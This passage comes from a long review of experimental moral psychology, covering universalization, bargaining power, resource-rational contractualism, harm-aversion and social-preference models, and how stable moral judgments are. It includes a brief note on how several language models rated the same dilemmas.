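| Total welfare alone | 0.73 | 53% |
| Universalization alone | 0.65 | 42% |

Universalization adds nine percentage points to what the four outcome measures explain, slightly less than the number of places others lost contributes. Its effect is clear in some scenes. In one, a character sneaks onto a narrow path just after two others. This saves time overall and delays the others very little, but people judged it wrong. If everyone had rushed for the path, it would have jammed.

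The 79% calls for some caution because the model has five weights and a constant fitted to 39 averages, and Kwon and colleagues did not test it on held-out scenes. A standard correction for the number of predictors lowers the figure to about 76%, and the figure without universalization to about 67%, so the nine-point gain from universalization remains. The researchers also tried four ways of judging the imagined scramble and used the best one, total time, in their main model.

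The individual weights are less trustworthy than the model's overall fit because the predictors overlap so much. The weight on the time others lost, for example, changes from 33 to −18 when total welfare is left out. Kwon and colleagues describe all five predictors as significant, but their results table shows that the time others lost is not. They also report no noise ceiling, so it is unclear how much of the remaining 21% a better model could explain.

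The formula is short only because the simulation has already done most of the computation. Someone who judges a line-cutter this way has to imagine eight people moving through a crowded space, and the model represents the result as one number. The fishing model did not need a simulation because the experimenter stated the result in the story.

Kwon and colleagues counted any rating of 0 or above as permission, and by that standard no participant condemned every scene, in sharp contrast to the story about Hank. When they fitted the model to each person separately, universalization was a significant predictor for 64% of people, places lost for 59% and total welfare for 51%. These percentages are a rough guide to how many people reason in each way, because each person gave only 39 ratings and the predictors overlap, so the fit can easily assign one predictor's effect to another.

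The effect also appears outside the United States. *How universal is universalization?* reports a video-game study of rule-breaking with 2,652 participants in 20 countries. Universalization played an important part in people's judgments in every country, although its strength varied.

### Bargaining power

In a real negotiation, the person who needs the deal less usually gets better terms. If moral judgments follow imagined agreements, people should allow that person more freedom, even if this seems unfair. Le Pargneux and Cushman tested this prediction in five experiments with 3,025 people (*Moral Judgment Is Sensitive to Bargaining Power*).

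In one story, Frank has dropped his wedding ring down a well and Sam has dropped a cheap watch. One of them must climb down into the mud while the other holds the rope. Sam has more bargaining power because he would lose very little by walking away. Total welfare is the same whichever man climbs down, since either man would get just as muddy and they would recover both items.

Participants rated, from 0 to 100, how appropriate it would be for one man to ask the other to go down. Across seven such stories, requests from the stronger party averaged 60 and requests from the weaker party 42. For flat refusals to do the unpleasant job, the averages were 53 and 32. The gap was widest in a story about two colleagues closing a deal that would earn only one of them a $100,000 bonus. Participants rated a refusal at 69 from the colleague with no bonus at stake and at 21 from the other.

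A third experiment produced a result that formulas based on bargaining do not easily explain. Le Pargneux and Cushman varied how much the weaker party stood to lose, for example by changing the bonus from $1,000 to $10,000 or $100,000. In standard bargaining theory, a bigger imbalance leads to a more lopsided deal. But the average rating of the weaker party's refusal hardly changed across the three levels (33, 31 and 31). People seemed to notice which party had the stronger position but not how much stronger it was. A simple rule that whoever gains more should do the work would produce the same pattern without any imagined negotiation.

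The effect was also smaller when one party's advantage came from having better alternatives, such as another willing business partner. For refusals, it was about half as large as before. For requests, it almost disappeared, with averages of 54.5 and 51.9, and was slightly reversed in one of the five stories.

Judgments about dividing money seem to follow bargaining theory more closely. In *How the logic of bargaining shapes moral judgments about resource divisions*, Roberts-Gaal, Le Pargneux and Cushman (2025) asked people to choose the morally best split of a fixed sum. When the two parties had to agree on the split, or could each trade with a third party, participants overwhelmingly favored the party in the stronger position, and classic bargaining models predicted their answers precisely. When the money was a donation, participants instead favored equality or the worse-off party. *Hard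 bargains and even splits* reports the same pattern among 6,304 people in nine countries.

A bargaining formula is not enough by itself, because the same inequality between two people favors the richer one in a negotiation and the poorer one in a donation. A model therefore needs the type of situation as an input before it can use the formula, and in these experiments the researchers supplied it.

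People can also recognise a rational agreement and still think it immoral. Malter and Metcalfe, in *Rational contractualist solutions are not perceived as moral*, asked participants about two scenarios with solutions drawn from John Nash's bargaining theory. More than 80% judged one solution immoral, and "immoral" was also the most common answer about the other.

### How much agreement adds, and for how many people

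The line-cutting model explains 79% of the variance between averages. Most of the other experiments changed one fact about a story, and the sizes of their effects show how much that fact explains about single answers:

| Fact that varied | Participants | Share of variance in single answers |
|---|---|---|
| Whether others want the hook | 608 | 10% |
| Whether the lake has a limit | 250 | 23% |
| Whether Hank's neighbour is reasonable | 727 | 9% |
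| Who has more bargaining power (requests) | 386 | 10% |
| Who has more bargaining power (refusals) | 366 | 14% |

The figures are rough conversions of the published statistics, not scores for whole models. The bargaining-power rows use the first set of stories. A simple count of an act's actual consequences would leave out every fact in the table, so the table gives an idea of what agreement can add to such a count.

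The improvement comes mainly from some of the participants. About a quarter changed their answers with the number of people who wanted the hook. About 40% would let Hank break the property rule for at least one request they saw, and universalization helped predict the ratings of nearly two thirds of those who judged line-cutters. The line-cutting figure may be higher more because of the rule than because of the participants, since everyone in that study accepted some exceptions to it.

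The other 90% of the variance in the first row is all noise if the fishing averages come from everybody universalizing unreliably, but all stable disagreement if they come from a divided population. A model could predict that disagreement if it knew each person's group.

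## Experiments on when people think harder: resource-rational models

In the rule-breaking experiments, some people gave the same answer whatever the details, while others weighed each case. Resource-rational models are meant to explain such differences by the trade-off between accuracy and effort. Levine and colleagues call their version a "triple theory" because it includes rules, outcomes and agreements.

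### Agreement as the ideal, with shortcuts

According to the theory, the most accurate way to settle a conflict of interests is for everyone affected to negotiate about the case at hand. People rarely have time for this, so they save effort in two ways.

One shortcut is to imagine what people would agree to if they met, as in virtual bargaining. Reusing an old agreement takes even less effort. For example, suppose a professor says nothing when a student is late on the first day. The student will feel unfairly treated if the professor penalises the same lateness on the second day.

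The other way is to agree on something more general than the case at hand. Two friends can agree, usually without saying so, on how much each should care about the other's interests, and then work out which favors are worth doing. In this theory, such agreements set the weights used in outcome calculations. People can also agree on a rule, such as tipping 20% for good service. Following a rule takes the least effort, because nobody has to imagine a negotiation or predict an outcome, but any rule broad enough to be useful will sometimes give the wrong answer.

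Earlier psychologists also described moral rules as shortcuts, but to the greatest total welfare rather than to agreement. Levine and colleagues argue that agreement explains some ordinary judgments better. A promise seems to bind people until both parties would drop it, even if breaking it would do slightly more good overall. A teacher may make sacrifices for a pupil during term but not during the holidays. This difference makes sense if the teacher has taken on a duty that applies at school, but is puzzling if the teacher always gives the pupil's welfare the same weight.

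Levine and colleagues say that the theory doesn't explain why people condemn acts without victims, such as eating certain foods, or why parents feel a duty to their infants, who have no bargaining power. It also appears to imply that very low pay is acceptable if a desperate worker agrees to it, though many people think such deals are wrong.

### When extra effort pays

Levine and colleagues describe the trade-off between accuracy and effort in words. A simple way to write it is

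$$V_m = S\,a_m - e_m$$

Here $S$ is the size of the stakes, $a_m$ is the expected accuracy of method $m$, $e_m$ is the effort it takes, and a person uses the method with the highest value, $V_m$. Accuracy means closeness to what a real negotiation would produce. All the numbers in this table are invented:

| Method | Accuracy | Effort | Value at stakes of 10 | At 40 | At 100 | At 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
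| Rule | 0.70 | 1 | **6** | 27 | 69 | 699 |
| Outcome calculation | 0.85 | 4 | 4.5 | **30** | 81 | 846 |
| Imagined bargain | 0.95 | 10 | −0.5 | 28 | **85** | 940 |
| Real negotiation | 1.00 | 40 | −30 | 0 | 60 | **960** |

This person follows the rule when the stakes are 10, calculates outcomes at 40, imagines a bargain at 100 and calls a meeting at 1,000. Harder thinking is also more worthwhile in unfamiliar cases. If the rule's accuracy fell to 0.50 in a strange situation, its value at stakes of 10 would drop to 4, and calculating outcomes would become the better choice.

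With other numbers, the switches would come at different points but in the same direction. Raising the stakes multiplies the value of a harder method's extra accuracy but doesn't change the extra effort it takes, so a method worth the effort at one level of stakes is worth it at every higher level. Researchers can therefore test the theory by raising the stakes and checking whether people move away from rules, without measuring accuracy or effort.

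### Raising the stakes in two dilemmas

In *Resource-rational moral judgment*, Wu and colleagues ran this test on 200 people, 50 in each of four groups. In one story, a doctor at an urgent care clinic faces a line of ten patients, and the first in line is not the sickest. The symptoms range from low to medium severity in the low-stakes version and from medium to high in the high-stakes version. In the other story, a stranger offers Hank money to paint ten neighbors' front doors blue. The offer is $50,000 in one version and $5 million in the other. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how acceptable it would be to follow the usual rule and how acceptable it would be to break it.

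| Action | Low stakes | High stakes | Share of variance in single answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat the first patient first | 5.6 | 4.0 | 21% |
| Treat someone else first | 4.2 | 5.4 | 13% |
| Turn the stranger away | 6.4 | 5.9 | 3% |
| Paint the doors | 4.4 | 5.3 | 8% |

The last column is a rough conversion of the published statistics. All four ratings moved in the predicted direction, although the change in the third was barely significant. At the clinic, high stakes made breaking the rule more acceptable than following it. In the other story, people preferred turning the stranger away even when the offer was $5 million.

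These ratings would probably look much the same even if nobody changed method. Suppose everyone always weighs the harm to the sickest patient against the unfairness of skipping the line. Wu and colleagues kept the gap in severity between the first patient and the sickest one the same in both versions, but people may care more about the step from a moderate illness to a grave one than about the step from a mild illness to a moderate one. If so, the harm will outweigh the unfairness more often in the high-stakes version. Similarly, the bargaining formula for Hank's earlier dilemma predicts more acceptance as the offer grows, even if nobody switches from a rule to a bargain.

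The payments people recommended are better evidence of a switch. Participants said how much of the money, if any, Hank should give each neighbor if he accepted. With $5 million on offer, the answers clustered around an even split, which is characteristic of bargaining. With $50,000 they did not, and more people suggested small sums that would roughly cover the damage. Someone who bargained in both versions would have no obvious reason to give the neighbors a smaller share of the smaller offer, since covering the damage would take up more of it. But Wu and colleagues report no statistical test of this difference.

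The experiment also did not measure effort. Wu and colleagues suggest that future studies limit people's time or encourage them to think for longer. Some earlier studies found that people who were rushed or distracted made fewer judgments based on consequences, as the theory would predict, while others found no effect or the opposite.

Imagining a bargain may not take much effort. Le Pargneux distinguishes picturing a whole negotiation, with offers and counter-offers, from thinking of an arrangement that would suit both sides, such as a 50–50 split. The second can be almost immediate, as when two people move a couch together, and existing experiments don't show whether people ever do more than that. If imagining a bargain is usually this easy, people have little reason to save it for important cases.

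Wu and colleagues also gave the stories to three language models, asking each question 50 times. GPT-4's ratings changed with the stakes for three of the four actions, but in its open-ended answers it always had the doctor treat the first person in line. Mixtral's ratings changed for one action and GPT-3.5's for none, but GPT-3.5 often failed to give a usable rating. Levine and colleagues have since proposed that developers build AI systems to make the trade-off deliberately.

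GPT-4's ratings make the human ratings harder to interpret. A model of this kind does about as much computation to produce a rating of 3 in a trivial case as in a grave one, so it was not saving computation when the stakes were low. It may have learned from human writing to give ratings that follow the stakes. Ratings can therefore show this pattern even when whoever gives them is not trading accuracy against effort.

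### Switchers, rule-followers and bargainers

In *Resource-Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, Trujillo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested the theory with a model of individual people. They used a case like Hank's and varied the stakes systematically. In their probabilistic model, people follow the rule when the stakes are low and imagine a bargain when the stakes are high.

About a third of participants fitted this description. Another third were best described as following the rule throughout, and the remaining third as bargaining throughout. A reversed model, in which people bargain over small matters and follow the rule for large ones, did not fit the data.

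This result helps with a problem from the fishing and line-cutting experiments, where an average could hide several kinds of people. But the theory's central prediction described only a minority. The other two thirds don't contradict the theory, because people may differ in how tiring they find bargaining. With the invented accuracies above, and a choice between only the rule and an imagined bargain, someone who needs 10 units of effort to bargain will switch to bargaining when the stakes reach 36. Someone who needs 2 units will switch at 4, and someone who needs 60 will switch at 236. In an experiment with stakes from 10 to 200, the first would switch, the second would always bargain and the third would always follow the rule.

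One formula can therefore produce all three groups. But the people who never switched would give the same answers if they had only one method, so all the evidence for switching comes from the third who did.

### The 2026 exchange over the theory

*Behavioral and Brain Sciences*, a journal that publishes long articles with short responses from other researchers, printed 27 commentaries on the theory in June 2026. Levine, Chater and colleagues reply in *Agreements and disagreements with resource-rational contractualism* that the commentaries help develop the theory and clarify its limitations, and they revise their ideas in response.

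Lieder, Cheung and Maier argue in *What is morality for?* that the trade-off also suits other moral ideals, and the formula above shows why this is a serious objection. If accuracy meant closeness to the greatest total welfare instead of to a negotiated agreement, the table would not change, and people would still abandon rules as the stakes rose.

*Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) develops a mathematical theory of this other kind. Its ideal reasoner adds up welfare across everyone affected and all future moments, counting later moments for less. Real reasoners save effort by looking only a few steps ahead, or by grouping individuals together and treating everyone in a group alike. On this account, philosophical theories such as deontology are efficient strategies for different kinds of problem.

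Wu and colleagues' clinic story can't settle the dispute because the harder method in it is comparing outcomes, which a consequentialist would regard as the ideal and Levine and colleagues would regard as a shortcut. In their original article, Levine and colleagues answer this sort of rival account with cases where agreement and total welfare favor different choices, such as Hank's choice between paying his neighbor and giving the money to charity. These cases support agreement as the ideal, but they don't test the trade-off with effort.

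Lloyd objects in *Animals, future generations, and resource-rational contractualism* that the theory leaves out more of ordinary morality than Levine and colleagues admit. Many people think it wrong to torment a dog or ruin the climate for people born in 2150, yet neither a dog nor an unborn person can bargain. Lloyd adds that rule-based and outcome-based theories can explain more than they allow.

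The original article accepts that the theory may not cover some duties to those who cannot bargain, but it also suggests ways to include them. People may extend a habit of fair treatment beyond the relationships that produced it, as when a shopkeeper is as polite to a passing tourist as to a regular customer. They may want a reputation for kindness. Or they may imagine an agreement like Rawls's, made behind a "veil of ignorance" about their own position. Each suggestion is plausible, but together they make it hard to think of a generous act that the theory could not explain afterwards.

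The title of one commentary published with the reply mentions "the question of falsifiability" and contrasts partiality with impartiality. That contrast does make the theory harder to test. A bargain between two particular people should favor the stronger party, as moral judgments did in Le Pargneux and Cushman's experiments. But Levine and colleagues also suggest that a whole society bargaining over general rules might settle on equal treatment, since everyone is sometimes in the weaker position. Unless the theory specifies beforehand which negotiation people will imagine, it can accommodate judgments that favor the stronger party as well as judgments that favor equality.

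In *The missing moral content in contractarian models*, Rompikuntla and Shivnekar make the related argument that the theory conflates contractarianism, in which self-interested people strike the best deal they can, with contractualism, in which people look for terms they can justify to one another. They propose adding standards of fairness to the bargaining models. Levine and colleagues had deliberately used "contractualist" for both traditions, and they leave open how much ordinary judgment relies on reasoning from behind Rawls's veil of ignorance, which belongs to the second tradition.

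Another commentary argues that the theory needs a precise account of how the mind represents contracts, and proposes a formal "legalese of thought". This could let researchers predict, for example, how many special cases people will remember before replacing them with a general rule. Ordinary code would be too rigid, because real agreements often leave terms vague on purpose. The commentary therefore suggests probabilistic programs, which could represent a clause such as "you may do this if you are confident that the other person wants it".

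The original article describes how people might make, reuse and revise agreements but does not specify such a language. Trujillo and colleagues' model provides part of what the commentary calls for because it makes probabilistic predictions, but it covers only a choice between one rule and one kind of bargain.

Critics in the same exchange also question the prediction about stakes. In trolley-style dilemmas the stakes are human lives, yet many people stick to a rule against killing instead of comparing the number of deaths. Levine and colleagues could answer that the man on the footbridge would never agree to be pushed, so a careful imagined bargain gives the same verdict as the rule. If so, we can't tell from the verdict how much thought went into it. *The challenge of moral hierarchy in resource-rational contractualism* (2026) similarly argues that computational capacity alone does not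 determine which method people use, partly because judgments that rely on stored rules persist.

### Why a theory with switching must predict the switches

A theory that lets people switch methods allows more patterns of answers, so a good fit is weaker evidence for it. Suppose an experimenter makes five offers of increasing size, each more than enough to compensate the neighbor, and a participant accepts or refuses each one, giving 32 possible patterns. If everybody uses one method throughout, only two patterns can occur, because a rule-follower refuses every offer and a bargainer accepts them all. If people may also switch once from the rule to bargaining as the offers grow, six patterns can occur. If they may switch once in either direction, ten can occur, and if they may switch at any time for reasons the theory doesn't specify, all 32 can.

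The prediction that higher stakes favor harder methods limits the possible patterns to six. In the invented experiment, a reversed model would also allow six patterns, so its failure would show that the direction of the switch matters, not just that a more flexible model fits better. This is why Trujillo and colleagues' comparison with the reversed model is useful.

The comparison is less useful for testing the theory against one in which people never switch between following a rule and weighing harms and benefits. Someone who always weighs the offer against a fixed reluctance to touch other people's property would also refuse the small offers and accept the large ones. An experimenter could separate the two theories by varying the damage as well as the offer. If people follow a rule when the offer is small, they should refuse to move a neighbor's doormat as firmly as they refuse to repaint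 the neighbor's house, and treat the two requests differently only when the offer is large. If they always weigh harms and benefits, they should treat the requests differently whatever the offer.

The theory's other triggers let it fit a wider range of results. Levine and colleagues also expect people to think harder when a situation is unfamiliar or when they suspect that they would personally gain from a new agreement. For example, an employee who would lose a desirable office under a seniority rule might win it by negotiating. If researchers judge how unfamiliar a case was only after seeing the answers, they can explain almost any unexpected switch. They would learn more by having a separate group rate the cases for stakes and familiarity. They could then estimate each participant's switch point from some of the cases and predict that participant's answers to the rest.

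Nobody appears to have fitted the whole theory to a large dataset. Wu and colleagues compared a rule with one other method in each of two stories, and Trujillo and colleagues modelled two methods in one kind of case. A full test would need a single model containing all the methods, with estimates of what each party stands to gain or lose and how much effort each method takes. The Moral Machine has millions of answers, but its pictures provide little of this information. Some of its dilemmas also include dogs and cats, so a modeller would have to decide how a theory based on agreement applies to animals.

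## Choices with real money and real harm

Most participants in the experiments so far had nothing to lose by their answers. A participant could say that Hank should turn down $5 million without giving up any money. When researchers pay people for their choices and carry out the consequences, keeping to a principle costs money. Paid choices are a useful check because, according to *Harm to others outweighs harm to self in moral decision making*, there is evidence that hypothetical judgments do not accurately predict what people do.

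Paid experiments also tend to collect many choices from each person. With a hundred or more choices per person, researchers can fit a model to each participant separately. They could not do this in the first fishing experiment because each participant gave only one answer.

### The price of an electric shock

In *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* (2015), Crockett, Siegel and colleagues had 175 volunteers choose between amounts of money and pain. The researchers first adjusted an electric shock until each person found it mildly painful. Each volunteer then made 172 choices between more money with more shocks and less money with fewer. The money always went to the volunteer, but the shocks went to the volunteer in some trials and to an anonymous stranger in others. At the end, a computer picked one choice to carry out. People had to act to increase the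 shocks in some trials and to reduce them in others, so the researchers could separate reluctance to harm from reluctance to act.

The basic model has one main number, the harm aversion κ, which lies between 0 and 1:

$$V_{\text{harm}} = (1-\kappa)\,\Delta m - \kappa\,\Delta s$$

Here $\Delta m$ is the extra money from the more harmful option and $\Delta s$ is the number of extra shocks. The softmax rule turns the value into a probability of choosing that option. A person is indifferent when the money per extra shock equals κ/(1−κ), so this ratio is the price they put on a shock. If κ is 0.3 and money is in pounds, the price is about 43p. An offer of £6 for ten extra shocks then has a value of 1.2, and with a steepness of 1 the person accepts it 77% of the time. An offer of £3 for the same ten shocks has a value of −0.9, and the person accepts it 29% of the time.

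Crockett and colleagues' version has separate values of κ for shocks to oneself and shocks to the stranger, plus a number for loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains. It correctly predicted 84% of choices in one group of volunteers and 85% in another. The hybrid model of the Moral Machine data predicted 76%, but the two scores aren't comparable because Crockett and colleagues fitted their model to each person's own choices, and every option could be described by two quantities. Accuracy also overstates how well a model explains the choices of anyone who nearly always takes the money or nearly always refuses it.

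In one study's placebo group, the fitted prices were about 35p for each shock to oneself and 44p for each shock to the stranger. This pattern, called hyperaltruism, contradicts the usual assumption in economic models that people care about others no more than about themselves, and often much less. It also appeared in a hypothetical online version, described in *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, where people chose the less painful option in 46% of trials when a stranger would get the shocks and in 37% when they would get them themselves.

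How far it generalises is less clear. Yu and colleagues count an independent experiment as a replication, but Volz's report of it, *Harm to self outweighs benefit to others in moral decision making*, describes the participants as showing "egoistically biased altruism". *Oxytocin restores context-specific hyperaltruistic preference* fits four values of κ per person because it treats choices about gaining money separately from choices about losing it. If the same person's κ differs between gains and losses, it is not a fixed exchange rate that researchers could measure once and use everywhere.

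Choices alone can't show whether people with a high κ dislike the stranger's pain or the money earned by causing it, but brain scans give some evidence that it's the money they dislike. Yu and colleagues report that the more hyperaltruistic people were, the less their dorsal striatum, a reward-related region, responded to money earned by shocking the stranger relative to money from shocking themselves. No region's response to pain varied with hyperaltruism in the same way.

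Drugs can also change how much people want to be paid per shock. Volunteers who took a single dose of citalopram, an antidepressant that acts on serotonin, wanted 60p per shock to themselves and 73p per shock to the stranger, far more than the placebo group. The drug did not detectably change their pain thresholds or their loss aversion. κ changed while these measures did not, which suggests that it does more than absorb the model's errors.

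### Caring about other people's money

Economists use similar formulas, called social-preference models, for choices about dividing money. Bruhin, Fehr and Schunk (2018), in *The Many Faces of Human Sociality*, give a person's own payoff and the other person's payoff weights that add up to 1:

$$U = (1-w)\,\Pi_{\text{own}} + w\,\Pi_{\text{other}}$$

The weight $w$ depends on whether the person is ahead of or behind the other, so the model can represent feelings about inequality as well as general kindness. $w$ also rises or falls if the other person has just behaved kindly or unkindly. A negative $w$ means the person would pay to make the other poorer.

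Swiss students made 117 choices between two divisions of money, and made them again three months later. Bruhin and colleagues then used a statistical method that looks for groups of people with similar weights, without specifying in advance what the groups should be like. Three groups gave the clearest and most stable division:

| Type | Share of students | When ahead | When behind |
|---|---|---|---|
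| Strongly altruistic | about 40% | pays 86 cents to give the other $1 | pays 19 cents to give $1 |
| Moderately altruistic | about 50% | pays 15 cents to give $1 | pays 7 cents to give $1 |
| Behindness averse | about 10% | roughly selfish | pays 78 cents to take $1 away |

A single set of weights for everybody would describe a mildly generous person, and the third group's choices would count as mistakes. Of the 174 students who came back after three months, 160 chose consistently enough to estimate their individual weights, and 76% of those 160 fell into the same type as before.

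The researchers also used the weights to predict what the same students would do in different games, which is a harder test than predicting original choices that had been held back. In ten trust games, students decided whether to repay someone who had trusted them, and the cost of repaying varied from game to game. Personality, cognitive ability and demographics explained 5.9% of the variance in these decisions. Adding predictions based on the three types raised the figure to 34.9%, and also adding each student's own weights raised it only to 37.4%. In games about rewarding and punishing, the three figures were 3.5%, 26.7% and 30.2%.

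Some of the jump from 5.9% to 34.9% must come from the cost of repaying, which the predictions include but a personality score can't reflect. The small step from 34.9% to 37.4% is more informative, because it shows that the types predict almost as well as the individual estimates while using 12 preference weights in total instead of 640.

The errors were systematic, though. The model predicted that behindness-averse students would never repay trust, but they often did when it cost them little. It also predicted that neither altruistic type would ever punish, but both punished people who had treated them unkindly. Bruhin and colleagues suspect that the strength of these reactions depends on how kind or hostile an act seems. Their formula treats kindness as a yes-or-no input set by the experimenter, so some of the error may come from how kindness is recognised rather than how it is combined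 with other features.

### Three types again, but different ones

Fehr, Epper and Senn (2023), in *The Fundamental Properties, Stability and Predictive Power of Distributional Preferences*, repeated the exercise with 1,731 people broadly representative of French- and German-speaking Switzerland. They again found three types. The largest, the inequality-averse, made up 45% to 54% of people depending on the data set. They paid to reduce inequality whether they had more or less than the other person, even if that meant making a richer person poorer. Another 30% to 42% were altruists, who gave to people worse off than themselves but did not pay to make anyone poorer. The remaining 10% to 24% were mostly selfish. When the researchers allowed a fourth group, it held fewer than 2% of people in three of the four data sets, and in the other it split the inequality-averse type in two.

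A small number of types describes both samples well, but the lists of types differ. The student sample had no selfish type and no type that disliked inequality in both directions. Students may differ from the general public, but the studies also offered different options. Bruhin and colleagues never offered an equal split, while Fehr and colleagues offered one in every choice they used to identify the types. The types each study found may therefore partly reflect the options it offered.

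Fehr and colleagues then predicted choices from new menus, which had seven options each and no equal split. The three-type model correctly predicted the choice 66.5% to 72.5% of the time, compared with 14% for random guessing. A model with separate weights for every person did about equally well, at 67.9% to 70.4%. A standard machine-learning method reproduced at least 96.8% of the choices it was trained on but predicted only 27.9% to 33.0% of the new ones.

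With the Moral Machine data, the flexible method was the benchmark for compact models. Here it predicted much worse than the compact model because of the data available. The neural network was trained on millions of answers and tested on dilemmas from the same generator. The machine-learning method in the Swiss study was trained on only twelve menus, all containing an equal split, and then tested on menus without one. A person who always picks the middle option on the first kind of menu because it is equal will pick an extreme option on the second kind. The compact model can predict this because economists had built a comparison of the two payoffs into it.

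People can also differ in the principle they apply. In a 2019 experiment, van Baar, Chang and Sanfey used a trust game in which only the person repaying knew how much the investor's money had grown. Someone who dislikes inequality would share the real amount equally, while someone who wants to avoid guilt would return what the investor expects. Some participants consistently followed one of these principles. Others, whom the researchers called moral opportunists, switched between them. A formula that assigns each person one fixed principle would misdescribe the opportunists, whatever its weights.

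### Beating chance without compressing the data

All these scores improve when a model fits better, and a flexible model fits more easily. Cueva applies description length, which penalizes flexibility, to a Prisoner's Dilemma experiment by Miettinen, Kosfeld, Fehr and Weibull (2020). In this game, each of two players earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. One player moved first and the other responded. Each of 96 people stated what they would do as first mover, how they would respond to cooperation, and how they would respond to defection. With two options for each decision, there are eight possible plans.

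Cueva compares five theories. Selfish players care only about their own payoff. Altruists give the other player's payoff a fixed positive weight, and inequity-averse players dislike being ahead or behind. In the conditional welfare model, players care more about the other player's payoff when they are ahead. Homo Moralis players give some weight to what they would earn if the other player adopted the same strategy, an idea similar to universalization.

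| Theory | Plans allowed | People matched | Predictive success | Compression gain, no error | Compression gain, random error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 of 8 | 14% | 0.010 | −16.7% | −5.5% |
| Altruism | 3 of 8 | 22% | −0.156 | −40.1% | −24.4% |
| Inequity aversion | 3 of 8 | 50% | 0.125 | −11.9% | −4.0% |
| Conditional welfare | 4 of 8 | 56% | 0.062 | −16.1% | 0.2% |
| Homo Moralis | 3 of 8 | 55% | 0.177 | −6.7% | 10.7% |

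Predictive success, a score proposed by the economist Reinhard Selten, is the share of people whose plans a theory allows minus the share of all possible plans it allows. A theory that allowed plans at random would score about zero. Four of the five theories score higher than that, and altruism scores lower.

Compression gain measures how much a theory shortens a message that reports everyone's plan. Without any theory, one plan out of eight takes 3 bits. With the error-free version of Homo Moralis, a plan that the theory allows takes about 1.9 bits, and a plan that it rules out takes about 4.9. Because 45% of people chose plans that it rules out, the average is 3.2 bits. The theory therefore makes the message 6.7% longer, even though it predicts better than chance.

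The versions with random error use a softmax rule, so they treat some deviations as more likely than others. This helps every theory, but only two have a positive gain, and the gain for conditional welfare is barely above zero. Homo Moralis falls to about 2.7 bits. Nearly all of its improvement comes from one plan, always defecting, which 32 people chose and the error-free version counts as a complete miss.

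The most that any method could gain is 24%, using a code based on how often people actually chose each plan, which would need about 2.3 bits. Homo Moralis gains 10.7%, a little under half of that. It has little room to do better, because Cueva refits the theory to each person's plan and penalizes flexibility each time, and a plan contains only three choices. A model of 172 choices about shocks would have far more opportunity to offset that penalty.

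One simplification probably also lowers the theories' accuracy. Cueva assumes that all first movers have the same, accurate beliefs about how often others cooperate. A selfish player with those beliefs should cooperate as first mover and defect as second mover. A more pessimistic selfish player would always defect, as a third of the participants did. Miettinen and colleagues had asked participants for their beliefs, so a model that used the answers could predict some of these choices correctly.

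### What people do and what they think is right

Paid experiments record only payments, so the price someone puts on a shock doesn't show whether they think giving it is right. Similarly, a student who pays 78 cents to destroy a richer person's dollar may not think it is right to do so.

Yu and colleagues describe an experiment in which people first made their own choices about money and shocks, then rated how much blame others deserved for theirs. Blame rose with the pain caused and fell with the profit made, and the two have opposite effects on choices as well. People with a higher κ for strangers gave harm more weight, and profit less, when they blamed others. Choices and judgments are therefore related, but the same formula also suggests why they differ. If profit excuses harm, and people value their own profit more than anyone else's, they will excuse themselves more readily than others.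 *Hypocritical blame is associated with reduced prosocial motivation* uses the shock task to study such double standards. The "stranger" in that study was a confederate of the researchers, so participants believed they could cause real harm when they could not.

As in the earlier experiments, the researchers supply the features by stating on the screen how many shocks and how much money each option brings. They also supply the options, two or at most seven of them. By contrast, a landlord whose flat gets damp in winter has to think of the options, such as keeping quiet, warning the tenant, lowering the rent or fixing the wall, before weighing them.

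## Repeated and individual-level tests: noise and disagreement

If someone says on Monday that a bystander should divert a runaway trolley and says the opposite on Thursday, any model that makes one prediction for that person and that dilemma must get one of the answers wrong. This kind of error is noise. A model could predict stable disagreement between people, however, if its inputs identified who was answering. Most of the experiments so far can't separate noise from stable disagreement because participants answered each question only once.

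### The same dilemmas a week later

In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2023) had 288 people, nearly all of them British, judge six dilemmas twice, six to eight days apart. In each dilemma, someone could cause one person's death to save five others. Participants answered on a seven-point scale from "definitely should do it" to "definitely should not do it". The researchers changed the characters' names between sessions to make earlier answers harder to remember. A "reversal" is a move from one side of the scale's midpoint to the other.

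| Dilemma | Correlation between sessions (95% interval) | Ratings reversed (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Transplant | 0.61 (0.54–0.68) | 8% (5–11%) |
| Footbridge | 0.72 (0.66–0.77) | 10% (7–14%) |
| Baby | 0.74 (0.68–0.79) | 12% (9–16%) |
| Shark | 0.62 (0.54–0.69) | 16% (12–21%) |
| Expedition | 0.66 (0.59–0.72) | 16% (12–21%) |
| Gas | 0.55 (0.47–0.63) | 20% (16–26%) |
| All six | 0.66 (0.58–0.72) | 14% |

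A correlation of 0.66 means that about two thirds of the variance between people's ratings of a dilemma is stable from one week to the next. The transplant dilemma has the fewest reversals but a fairly low correlation, probably because most people rated it similarly, which left few lasting differences between them to detect.

The reversals were large, averaging 3.6 points on a scale six points long. Since 54% of people reversed at least one rating, the reversals did not come from just a few careless participants.

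To check whether people had changed their minds for good reasons, the researchers held a third session and analysed the answers of 241 of the participants. Someone persuaded by an argument should stay persuaded, but people who had reversed a rating between the first two sessions had about five times the odds of reversing again. Only 16% said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind about any of them.

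Rehren (2020), in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that answers to two questionnaires about morality were about as unstable as judgments of sacrificial dilemmas such as the trolley problem.

### From a reversal rate to an accuracy ceiling

Suppose that 14% of yes-or-no answers change from one week to the next. If everyone is equally consistent and gives their usual answer with probability $q$, two answers will differ with probability

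$$2q(1-q) = 0.14$$

which makes $q$ about 0.92. A model that knew everybody's usual answer would therefore be right 92% of the time.

The same 14% could come from a very different population, in which 72% of people never change their answer and 28% toss a coin each time. Half of the coin-tossers would change their answer, which is 14% of everyone. The best possible model would then be right about all of the first group and half of the second, or 86% of people. The ceiling for this reversal rate is therefore between 86% and 92%, depending on how unevenly people share the inconsistency. (The calculation ignores ratings at the midpoint of the scale.)

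### Choosing who gets a kidney

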